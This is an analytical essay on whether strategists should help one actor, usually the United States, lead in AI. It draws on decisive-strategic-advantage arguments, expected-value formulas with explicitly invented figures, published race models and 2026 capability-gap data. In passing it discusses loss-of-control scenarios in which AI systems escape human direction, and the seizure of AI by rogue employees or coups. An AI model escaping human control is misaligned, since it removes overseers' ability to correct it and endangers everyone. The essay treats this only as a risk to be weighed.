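# Whether to back an AI leader when it is uncertain who will lead and how each would act

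## Why the case for a single AI leader depends on who leads

A handful of companies, most of them American, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and their closest pursuers are Chinese. Many people in the field expect later systems to match human experts at most intellectual work, and some expect AI to take over the research that produces better AI. Whoever is ahead when that happens could gain a great deal of power over everyone else. The systems could also escape human direction (loss of control), whoever builds them. Because of these two dangers, some strategists think the world is safer if one actor is well ahead of the rest. In practice they advise helping a particular actor, usually the United States and its allies, to get there. Whether this advice is good depends on who will end up ahead and what that actor would do, and people disagree about both.

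### What it means to lead

Leading in AI means being ahead of all rivals in the most capable AI by a stated margin at a stated time, though people often leave out both. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that Chinese labs are about six to seven months behind American ones. It estimates that they would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not copy proven methods, train on the outputs of American models and pick up leaked ideas. So the size of the lead depends partly on how well the leader keeps its secrets.

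It also depends on what is measured. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the American lead in models at six to nine months and says the United States has roughly seven times China's computing capacity. It also notes that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of electrical generating capacity since 2020, against about 200 in the United States. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that electricity matters little here because China lacks the advanced chips to turn it into computing. Qian also asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

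A decisive strategic advantage is superiority large enough for its holder to dominate the world if it chose to, which is much more than a lead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book on superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage is relative, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so now, and that dominating the world may require much more than being able to threaten destruction. Several states today could destroy a great deal with nuclear weapons, but none of them can dominate the rest.

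Writers disagree about whether a lead of a few months could grow into that kind of superiority. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a blogger's summary of Bostrom's chapter on the question, Bostrom thinks it could. He expects progress to become explosive past a certain point, and a project that passed that point months before the others might then be able to shut them down. Scott Alexander is more doubtful in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He points out that when the United States built the atomic bomb, its enemies had only ordinary bombs, but when it built stealth aircraft, its enemies' planes were only slightly worse. He thinks AI is more like stealth aircraft unless it begins to improve itself in a runaway loop. Daniel Kokotajlo, in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, concedes that no single nation pulled away from all the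 others in the Industrial Revolution, but thinks one project could do so with AI, even without a sudden jump.

In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI would enable a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, because nobody could test such an attack and the defender has too many ways to hide and improvise. If he is right, other nuclear states could still retaliate against a country with an enormous AI lead.

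### Why a clear leader might be safer

The case for a single leader begins with the time that safety work takes. Testing a new model, working out why it misbehaves and protecting it from thieves all take weeks or months. A developer whose rival is close behind loses ground during that time, while a developer with a year's lead can do the work and stay ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in Situational Awareness' *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail* that every month of lead will matter for safety, and that the risks are greatest when democracies and authoritarian states race neck and neck. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, recommends in GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* that the United States build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic,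 argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that democracies can slow down by as much as they are ahead, but that Chinese projects will overtake them if they slow down more than that.

In his chapter of the RAND collection, Miles Brundage also argues that fierce competition rewards companies and countries for skimping on safety and security, and he thinks this is already visible in the commercial sector. A wide lead would ease some of that pressure on the leader. It would do less for those behind, who might well take more risks to catch up, and an accident in a trailing lab can still be a catastrophe.

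A leader with power over the others is therefore appealing. If it had a decisive strategic advantage, it could block reckless projects, and even without one it could set an example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes companies copying one another's safety practices so as not to lose recruits and customers, and he thinks the leading company does more than the others to raise standards. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field, which uses up some of the time a lead is supposed to provide.

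Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, rejects this approach in *The Hopium Wars*. He argues that if the West races for a lead, China will race too, both will cut corners, and both will lose, because researchers are closer to building human-level AI than to knowing how to control it. Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, could greatly reduce the danger. Tegmark thinks it highly unlikely that anyone will solve alignment in time if companies simply keep scaling up. If he is right, a one-year lead would help very little, whoever holds it. Alexander's position is somewhere in between. He thinks it would be best for everyone to cooperate on a solution, and second best for the careful people to win.

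### The wrong-leader problem

Even if Amodei is right about time, a margin only allows the leader to be cautious. For the rest of the world to benefit, the leader has to believe it has the margin, choose to use it for safety, and still be the leader when the dangerous systems arrive.

Qian's essay gives reason to doubt that leaders will believe they are ahead. Evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, but people in Washington still describe China as catching up or about to win. Qian thinks this is mostly because anxious people focus on evidence that confirms their fears. An anxious government will always want a slightly bigger lead before it slows down.

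Even in a favourable case, it is hard for outsiders to check whether a leader would choose to give up some of its lead. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in the Tech Trenches newsletter, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training starts. The article accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. So the company probably did give up some of its lead, but outsiders cannot tell how much. Amodei's proposed remedy is to give independent evaluators the same access as employees.

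A policy that enlarges a lead also enlarges it for whoever later inherits it, steals it or takes it over. Export controls that one president imposes on advanced chips go on helping the next, whatever that president wants to do with AI. A company's board can replace its chief executive. A thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) gets the result of years of spending without having shown the caution that was supposed to come with it. The theft may not make the thief the leader, but it wipes out the leader's margin and leaves two actors holding the more powerful system instead of one.

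Someone could also seize the system from whoever built it. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, asks how long somebody would need to control a superintelligent system to gain a decisive advantage, and whether a rogue employee could do it in a few hours or the officers of a military coup in a few days. If hours were enough, we could learn little about who would end up using the system from the character of the company or country that built it. Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh industry, alliances and everything else that makes a country strong.

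Things could also go wrong if the favoured actor keeps the lead. In The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei himself lists tools that governments could turn on their own citizens, including swarms of autonomous weapons, AI-run mass surveillance and propaganda tailored to each person over years. He wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

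### The possible leaders

People who write about this have several candidates in mind:

- The United States, alone or with allied democracies. Anthropic is among those who say that democracies must stay ahead.
- China, whose lead most American strategists fear.
- A single company, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.
- A government project. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the model of the Manhattan Project.
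- An international project, in which several states would build advanced AI together. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose something looser in the RAND collection, a cartel of leading states and firms that would enforce common standards without building the technology jointly.

The candidates on this list overlap, because every company on it operates under a government that can give it orders. In June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns that it did not define. Backing a careful company may therefore mean, in effect, backing whichever administration is in office at the time.

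### Comparing leaders and comparing options

A strategist who asks whether the world would go better under American or Chinese leadership is comparing leaders, but can choose only among options, such as tightening export controls, funding a lab, arguing for a slowdown or working on a treaty. An option shifts the chances of who leads without settling it, and may also change how dangerous the race is.

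A coin toss shows why the difference matters. A ticket pays £10 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Its expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

$$0.5 \times £10 + 0.5 \times £0 = £5$$

Now somebody offers to weight the coin, for £2, so that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The ticket's expected value rises to £6, but only £4 is left after the fee, which is less than the ticket was worth before. Paying is therefore a mistake, even though heads is still the better result. Similarly, a person can firmly prefer one AI leader to another and still reject a policy that favours it, if the policy shifts the odds only slightly and makes an accident more likely. The next section works through an invented example with several leaders and several options.

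The coin is a case of risk, because everyone knows the odds. The economist Frank Knight separated risk in this sense from uncertainty in 1921, and later writers on policy use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the causal model or the values to use. The debate about AI leadership involves all three problems. Tegmark and Amodei disagree about how likely alignment work is to succeed in time. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps and Brundage disagree about what makes a race dangerous. Kreps thinks a faster and more open race could be more stable because, in her view, the danger lies in a long period in which states guess at each other's abilities, while Brundage thinks the speed itself is the danger.

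Evidence might one day settle their disagreement, but it is less likely to settle disagreements about values. Alexander suspects that Xi Jinping, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg would all be tolerable rulers of a world made immensely rich by AI, and that choosing between their systems is not worth much extra risk to human survival. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in September 2026, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" (quoted in Mike Elgan, *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*, 2026). Alexander and Bessent would choose differently even if they agreed on the probabilities.

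### The debate in late 2026

Bessent's view is close to official American policy. At a summit of Pacific Rim countries in Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump called the United States the world leader in superintelligence and rejected any "globalist regulation" of it (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Xi had said in July that AI should not be one country's solo performance. The two governments had still agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on the subject (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). After Shenzhen, Bessent said that both presidents wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, though no written statement from the talks included this (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). He added that the agreement had nothing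 to do with the competition and that American labs needed to keep their lead (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

On 16 November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal warned that rapidly self-improving AI could threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) adds in *Trump on superintelligence* that the article did not call for slowing down, and that some readers may see it as the journal's own view rather than a sign of a policy change.

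The American companies have moved further towards restraint than their government has. Anthropic delayed training, and Amodei proposed in an essay that there be legal speed limits on AI that improves itself, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Hours later the heads of OpenAI suggested flexible limits on how far AI should surpass humans, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei still opposes a full stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, which would leave no AI leader to back.

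## Setting out the options and finding which inputs matter

Before doing any arithmetic, a strategist has to decide whose welfare to count, what the scale measures and which options to compare. People who argue about the AI race often leave these choices unstated.

### Whose good counts

In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* (Convergence Analysis), Mateusz remarks that people who want the United States to dominate tend not to say for whom this would be good. When pressed, they usually answer that it would be good for American, Western or democratic values, or for humans in general, which are different standards. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) treat the case for racing as a claim about national self-interest, in which a country should race if doing so serves its interests. They point out that anyone who thinks the country is also morally right to race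 has to add that its victory would be much better for the world. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches the most competent people in every intellectual field.)

A strategist who counts only Americans may give a future under Chinese leadership a very low score, because the United States would lose its security and much of its influence. One who counts everyone also has to consider how people in India, Nigeria and China would fare under each leader. This will often narrow the gap between the scores for American and Chinese leadership, though it could widen the gap if China treated outsiders worse than its own citizens.

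### What 0 and 1 stand for

A leader's conditional value is how good the future would be, on a scale from 0 to 1, if that leader is ahead and the world avoids catastrophe. A value of 1 is the best future any leader could realistically bring about, and 0 is a catastrophe that ruins everyone no matter who was ahead, such as a permanent loss of control or an all-out nuclear war.

The probability of catastrophe depends on how broadly the word is defined. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model the race as a game between two states and assume a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe when the winner has raced. They base the figure on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are nearer 5 per cent, but the 15 per cent also includes a permanent loss of human control and lasting damage to the world's institutions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum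 use a still wider definition, which includes anything as bad as 100 million deaths. A strategist who uses this definition will get a higher probability, and should score the outcome above 0, because a world that had lost 100 million people would have suffered terribly but would still have value if billions of others carried on.

Their list of catastrophes also includes a group that controls an obedient AGI and uses it to dominate the world for malevolent ends. Here that possibility belongs in the leader's conditional value, so including it in the chance of catastrophe as well would count it twice.

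Where a scale puts 0 can change the advice. Roussel and colleagues score a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, and a loss of control at −C. Adding C to each score and dividing by 1 + C converts them to a scale on which catastrophe is 0 and a safe win is still 1. If the loser gets nothing (W = 1), the rival's safe victory scores 0.5 on the new scale when loss of control is as bad as winning is good (C = 1), and 0.9 when it is nine times as bad (C = 9). So the more a strategist dreads catastrophe, the closer the scores for the two leaders' safe victories become, even if she has not changed her mind about either leader. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction needs to score it below 0.

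A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that rapid growth, scientific progress and cures for diseases do not require anyone to dominate, and that cooperation is the most likely way to achieve them. A future in which nobody has a decisive strategic advantage could therefore score very well, and the top of the scale should not be reserved for one side's victory.

### Which options to compare

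A government that prefers one leader to another still has to choose among several options. It can speed up its own AI developers or carry on as before. Roussel and colleagues study a moratorium, in which a state stops development until it can build superintelligence safely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss agreements between rivals, and also deterrence, in which each state threatens to sabotage any rival project that gets too far ahead. They doubt that deterrence could do more than cause delay, since better algorithms and chips would keep reducing the need for large data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States focus on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, for example by learning to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win or slow the race.

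Leaving out an option can make a poor one look good. The comparison below still covers only two options, doing nothing and backing the favoured actor, because two are enough to show how the inputs work. A later section adds a third. Doing nothing needs a forecast as much as backing does, since the race will go on without the strategist's help.

### Four claims behind the case for backing a leader

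Mateusz separates four claims that people usually run together in the American case for racing:

- **Possible.** AI could give one of today's superpowers a decisive strategic advantage.
- **Good.** Other things being equal, it would be good for the United States to be the one that gets it.
- **Achievable.** The United States can get it in present conditions, soon enough to justify the investment.
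- **Still best.** Racing remains the best way to make American values prevail even after rivals have reacted.

Most of the public argument is about the last of these, and Mateusz complains that the others slip in as background assumptions. But the strategic case for backing a leader depends on all of them. If a decisive advantage is impossible, the loser can resist the winner and perhaps catch up, so it matters less who leads. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say the stakes would fall without vanishing, because a lead would still bring money and bargaining power. If American dominance would not be good, backing raises the chance of a future no better than the alternative. If the advantage is out of reach, the United States runs the dangers of a race and ends up in something like the Cold War, with two heavily armed sides and neither able to win. Even if all of this goes America's way, racing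 can still be a mistake, because the rival's response may add more danger than the extra chance of leading justifies.

Nobody has to be certain of any of these claims. Someone who doubts that a decisive advantage is possible can average over the cases where it is and where it isn't, and will find a smaller difference between leaders than someone who is sure of it. But all four claims together can be no more likely than the least likely one, and two of them seem doubtful.

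One input is the claim that a decisive advantage is possible. Mateusz points out that the United States failed to impose the governments it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, despite being far stronger than its opponents. Even the people of North Sentinel, a small group living with stone-age tools on an island in the Bay of Bengal, have driven off every attempt at contact. This example is weaker than it looks, as Mateusz half admits, because no industrial country has much reason to try hard. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, adds that the race has no finish line comparable to landing on the Moon, and that new weapons have historically spread quickly to any country able to build them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the outcome may depend on the size of the lead. AI at capability level 30 might defeat a rival stuck at level 15, but not one at level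 29. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several unsettled research questions: what a decisive advantage would consist of, how intelligent the AI would have to be, and whether persuasion and propaganda could secure it without violence.

The claim that the United States can gain a decisive advantage in time assumes that it can keep rivals behind, but copying and theft can make catching up easier than moving ahead. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, might let the leader pull ahead despite this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that it would also make loss of control more likely, and a country that has lost control of its AI has no advantage to use. These doubts about a decisive advantage offer little comfort about safety because, as Mateusz notes, an AI system might be able to wreck civilisation without being able to give one country dependable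 supremacy.

### The formula

Expected value brings these pieces together. For each possible leader, take the chance that it leads, multiply by the chance that the world then avoids catastrophe, and multiply again by how good the future would be. Then add up the results:

$$V(\text{option}) = \sum_i p_i\,(1 - r_i)\,v_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance that leader $i$ leads, $r_i$ is the chance of catastrophe if it does, and $v_i$ is the value of its lead if there is no catastrophe. The chances of leading must add up to 1, so the list needs an entry for "nobody is clearly ahead" if that seems likely. Catastrophe scores 0, so it adds nothing to the total.

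An option works by changing $p_i$ and $r_i$. For simplicity, the formula keeps $v_i$ the same under every option. The end of this section relaxes that assumption.

### An invented example

The following figures are invented to show how the advice responds to the inputs. There are two possible leaders, a favoured actor and a rival. If the strategist does nothing, the favoured actor has a 0.6 chance of leading and the chance of catastrophe is 0.20. If she backs the favoured actor, its chance of leading rises to 0.7, but the race becomes more dangerous and the chance of catastrophe rises to 0.25. For simplicity, the chance of catastrophe is the same whichever actor leads. The favoured actor's conditional value is 0.8 and the rival's is 0.5.

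Doing nothing is worth

$$0.80 \times (0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.5) = 0.80 \times 0.68 = 0.544$$

and backing is worth

$$0.75 \times (0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.5) = 0.75 \times 0.71 = 0.5325$$

So the strategist should not back the favoured actor, even though she prefers it to the rival and her help would make it more likely to lead. But if she thinks much worse of the rival and gives it a conditional value of 0.1, while every other figure stays the same, she should back the favoured actor.

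| Illustrative figures | Do nothing | Back the favoured actor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the favoured actor leads | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Value of the option if the rival scores 0.5 | **0.544** | 0.5325 |
| Value of the option if the rival scores 0.1 | 0.416 | **0.4425** |

The two options are equally good when the rival's conditional value is about 0.38. Above that, the strategist should do nothing, and below it she should back the favoured actor. She can be quite unsure of the value and still know what to do, provided she is confident which side of 0.38 it falls on.

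### Where the advice reverses

The same break-even point can be found for any set of figures. Write $p$ and $r$ for the favoured actor's chance of leading and the chance of catastrophe if the strategist does nothing, and $p'$ and $r'$ for the same two chances if she backs it. Let $v_F$ and $v_R$ be the conditional values of the favoured actor and the rival. Whoever leads, the world gets at least $v_R$ if it avoids catastrophe, and it gets the gap $v_F - v_R$ on top if the favoured actor leads. Doing nothing is therefore worth $(1-r)[v_R + p(v_F - v_R)]$, and backing is worth $(1-r')[v_R + p'(v_F - v_R)]$. Backing is better when the second amount is larger, and after collecting terms that means

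$$(v_F - v_R)\,\big[(1-r')\,p' - (1-r)\,p\big] > v_R\,(r' - r)$$

The expression in square brackets is the change in the chance that the favoured actor leads *and* the world survives. In the illustrative example, that chance rises by only 0.045, from 0.48 to 0.525, because the added danger cancels nearly half of what the strategist would otherwise gain. The right-hand side is the loss that the added danger causes to the part of the future that would exist under either leader.

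With the rival at 0.5, the left side is 0.3 × 0.045 = 0.0135 and the right side is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, so backing is worse than not backing. With the rival at 0.1, the two sides are 0.0315 and 0.005, so backing is better. A better rival weakens the case for backing because it both narrows the gap and makes a catastrophe a greater loss.

The next table varies one illustrative input at a time and keeps the rest as they were.

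| Input | Figure in the example | If the rival scores 0.5, backing pays when this is | If the rival scores 0.1, backing pays when this is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the favoured actor leads, if backed | 0.70 | above 0.75 | above 0.65 |
| Chance of catastrophe, if the strategist backs it | 0.25 | below 0.234 | below 0.295 |
| Favoured actor's conditional value | 0.80 | above 1.06, which is off the scale | above 0.21 |

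With these chances, backing the favoured actor makes sense only if its future is more than about 2.1 times as good as the rival's. If the rival scores 0.5, even a perfect favoured actor, with a conditional value of 1, would not be good enough. A strategist therefore learns more by studying the rival than by dwelling on her own side's merits. The position of the 0 also matters, because moving it changes the ratio. On the scale of Roussel and colleagues, assuming the loser gets nothing, the ratio exceeds 2.1 only if loss of control is less than 0.9 times as bad as winning is good.

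The table also shows roughly how much the chance of leading must rise to offset added catastrophe risk. If the rival scores 0.5, offsetting five extra percentage points of risk takes about a fifteen-point rise in the chance of leading, or three points for each point of risk. If the rival scores 0.1, it takes about one point for each point of risk.

The favoured actor's starting chance of leading hardly matters here. With the ten-point gain and the five-point rise in danger held fixed, backing is the worse choice if the rival scores 0.5 and the better choice if it scores 0.1, for any starting chance from 0 to 0.9. The break-even score for the rival falls from 0.48 when the favoured actor starts with no chance to 0.30 when it starts at 0.9, because an actor that is already likely to win has more to lose from a more dangerous race. But a strategist needs to know how far her own action shifts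 the odds, and she cannot learn that from commentary on who is ahead this month.

The example leaves out one of the main arguments for a leader, that a careful actor would use its lead for safety. To include it, suppose that catastrophe is less likely by some fixed amount whenever the favoured actor leads, whichever option the strategist takes. With the rival at 0.5 and every other figure unchanged, that amount has to be about 14 percentage points before backing is the better option. If the strategist does nothing, the chance of catastrophe would then be 0.20 under the rival and about 0.06 under the favoured actor. Someone could believe this, but it is a much stronger claim than saying the favoured actor is somewhat more responsible.

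### Why pessimists should accept less added risk

A person who thinks that catastrophe is likely anyway may feel that a few more points of risk make little difference. In the formula they make more. Backing pays only while the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls by less than a certain fraction *of itself*:

$$\frac{r' - r}{1 - r} < \frac{(p' - p)(v_F - v_R)}{v_R + p'(v_F - v_R)}$$

With the illustrative figures, the right-hand side is about 12 per cent if the rival scores 0.1 and about 4 per cent if it scores 0.5. In the example, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 0.80 to 0.75, a relative fall of a little over 6 per cent, so the test is met if the rival scores 0.1 but not if it scores 0.5.

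The right-hand side does not contain $r$, so optimists and pessimists about control can accept the same percentage cut in the chance of survival, but they start from different chances. If the rival scores 0.1, a strategist who starts from a 0.20 chance of catastrophe can accept a rise of about 9.5 points. One who starts from 0.60 can accept only about 4.7, and should refuse a five-point rise that the other accepts. If the rival scores 0.5, the limits are 3.4 and 1.7 points. The pessimist's limit is lower because a better leader brings the gains she hopes for only if there is no catastrophe, and she starts with only a 0.40 chance of avoiding one.

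This gives people who fear loss of control a reason to be wary of racing even if they also fear the rival. The argument assumes that a pessimist expects backing to add as many points of risk as a less pessimistic person does. But if she thinks most of the danger comes from AI that somebody will build in any case, she may also think backing adds very little, and then her smaller limit may not rule it out.

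### How published models compare

Some formal models of the AI race have the same structure, but their authors make different choices about what an option changes. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, describe two equal countries that each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The country that gets AGI first receives $A$, and the other receives $B$. If either accelerates, both pay a cost $c$ for the extra danger. A country that sticks to the baseline while the other accelerates comes first with chance $x$, which is below one half. When the rival holds back, accelerating pays if

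$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

which is the extra chance of coming first, times the gap between first and second, set against the added danger. If the rival is already accelerating, both countries pay $c$ whatever the other one does, so holding back saves nothing and accelerating always pays. In the terms used above, $r'$ equals $r$, and any positive gap is enough. Much therefore depends on the assumption that one accelerating country brings all of the danger. The RAND researchers list it among the model's limits, since two countries accelerating might well be more dangerous than one.

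In a model by Roussel and colleagues, a winner that paused never causes a catastrophe, and a winner that raced causes one 15 per cent of the time. If two states are equally capable, the winner takes the whole prize, and there is little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas make it rational to pause alongside a pausing rival once loss of control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Against a rival that keeps racing, loss of control has to be about 8.9 times as bad. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, the two thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. The model has two players and one round, ends when somebody builds superintelligence, and includes no option between a complete pause and racing. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Even so, it illustrates how the same state, with the same fears, can have good reason to pause in one situation and race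 in another.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, asks when two rivals could both stop. Hunter Ash, who argues for racing, had claimed that stopping would be a mistake unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". The post finds that the threshold depends only on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. It is 50 per cent if they are equally large, 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is ninety-nine times as bad. How bad it would be to lose to the rival decided the example above, but it doesn't affect this threshold, which applies to a country whose rival has already agreed to stop. If the rival keeps building, the post's model favours building too, unless doom is certain. A reader objected that winning might be as good as doom is bad, if the winner's values went on to shape a vast future, and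 added that most people in charge of a superintelligence would probably produce good futures in the long run. The first point would push the threshold back up towards Ash's figure. The second would raise the rival's score in the formula, and so weaken the case for backing anyone against it.

### Inputs that move together

Varying one input at a time ignores the connections between some of them. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions which make racing look necessary also make it dangerous. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival, then a state that is about to lose has a strong reason to go to war first, and every state has a reason to cut corners on control. So a strategist who widens the gap between the two leaders because she believes the winner will dominate the world should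 usually also raise the added risk $r' - r$.

Some experimental evidence suggests that being behind makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, where the unsafe choice brought faster progress and a growing private risk. Falling behind led participants to choose unsafe development. They risked only their own payoffs, so the result doesn't show whether a government would risk everybody's survival. But it suggests that an option that pushes the rival further behind may make the rival less careful, and the strategist should include that in her estimate of $r'$.

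Racing could also change the favoured actor itself. Katzke and Futerman think it would undermine liberal democracy by concentrating power, which would lower the conditional value that made the favoured actor worth backing. In the illustrative example with the rival at 0.1, backing looked clearly right, but the advice reverses if racing reduces the favoured actor's conditional value from 0.8 to below about 0.75.

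## Estimating who will lead, and how one's own choice changes it

In the illustrative example, the favoured actor had a 0.6 chance of leading if the strategist did nothing and a 0.7 chance if she backed it. To estimate these chances, a real strategist needs to know who is ahead now, how likely that actor is to be ahead when AI becomes decisive, and how rivals will react to her help. There is plenty of evidence about the first and much less about the other two.

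### Who is ahead in 2026

The research institute Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

Epoch AI's figures for 2026 compare the best closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. According to Epoch, they have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in an earlier Epoch estimate. The gap is wider for hacking skills. In October 2026, Epoch's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the closed models.

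Other measures make the race look closer. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford's annual AI Index, which puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese lab will come first on a major leaderboard. By mid-2026 Chinese models had reached the top five on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers, but none had taken and held first place.

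The lead has been much less stable between companies than between countries. In Epoch's scores, Google took first place from OpenAI on 18 November 2025, lost it on 11 December, regained it on 19 February 2026 and lost it again on 5 March. These dates are uncertain. OpenAI's lead in December was less than one point, while Epoch's margin of error for each model is several points, and Epoch's earlier table still showed Google ahead at the end of the year.

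Forecasts of which company will lead depend heavily on how the forecaster weights different factors. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranks five companies on model quality, data, computing power, talent and the use of AI to speed up their own research. Google has the best average rank, at 2.0, followed by Anthropic at 2.6, but the forecaster picks Anthropic to lead at the end of 2026 because he thinks talent and automated research matter most. On his rankings, Anthropic overtakes Google once each of those two factors counts about 1.75 times as much as each of the others. He offers no evidence that would settle the weights, so his forecast should count for little more than his opinion that automated research will decide the race.

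A strategist can be fairly confident that an American company will have the best released model a year from now, but much less confident about which one. Her forecast also depends on how far ahead a leader must be. If a leader must be a year ahead, roughly the lead needed in the argument about buying time for safety, then the United States has led only occasionally since 2023, and she would have to give most of the probability to nobody being clearly ahead.

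### Why the measures disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how analysts turn scores into months. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so progress comes in steps and two models rarely have the same score. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to deal with this. An analyst can compare the trailing model with the leading model that scores just above it, with the one that scores just below it, or with a smooth line through the leaders' scores.

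The estimated American lead depends heavily on which models are compared and when. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's table. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, and GPT-5, which scores slightly lower than Kimi, had come out more than eight months earlier. The best American model on the day of Kimi's release was 6.1 points ahead. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so this gap equals about five months of progress. Three days later, OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 Pro alone widened the gap to about six and a half months.

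A lag can also hide how far ahead the best model is. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in June that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. Both scored about 51 on the index he used, while the best closed model scored 60. The 3.4 months is a fair measure of how quickly someone else reproduced a given ability, but the nine-point gap matters more for judging whether the leader could dominate the others.

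Estimates of the gap between open and closed models also depend on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. One likely reason is that developers can train their models on material resembling public tests. According to the post, private tests might exaggerate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies may run the models badly.

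A model can be behind on an index but still good enough for the work people want. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model in 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. This matters if the advantage of leading is commercial, but less if AI becomes decisive by speeding up AI research, because a lead of a few months could then matter a great deal.

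All of these measures cover only models that companies have released or let outsiders test, so a company that used its best system for its own research before selling it could be further ahead than any index shows.

### From today's lead to the decisive moment

The formula requires the chance that an actor will lead when AI becomes decisive. A lead today is evidence of that, but it becomes weaker the further off that date is, and the most capable developer may not be in control then.

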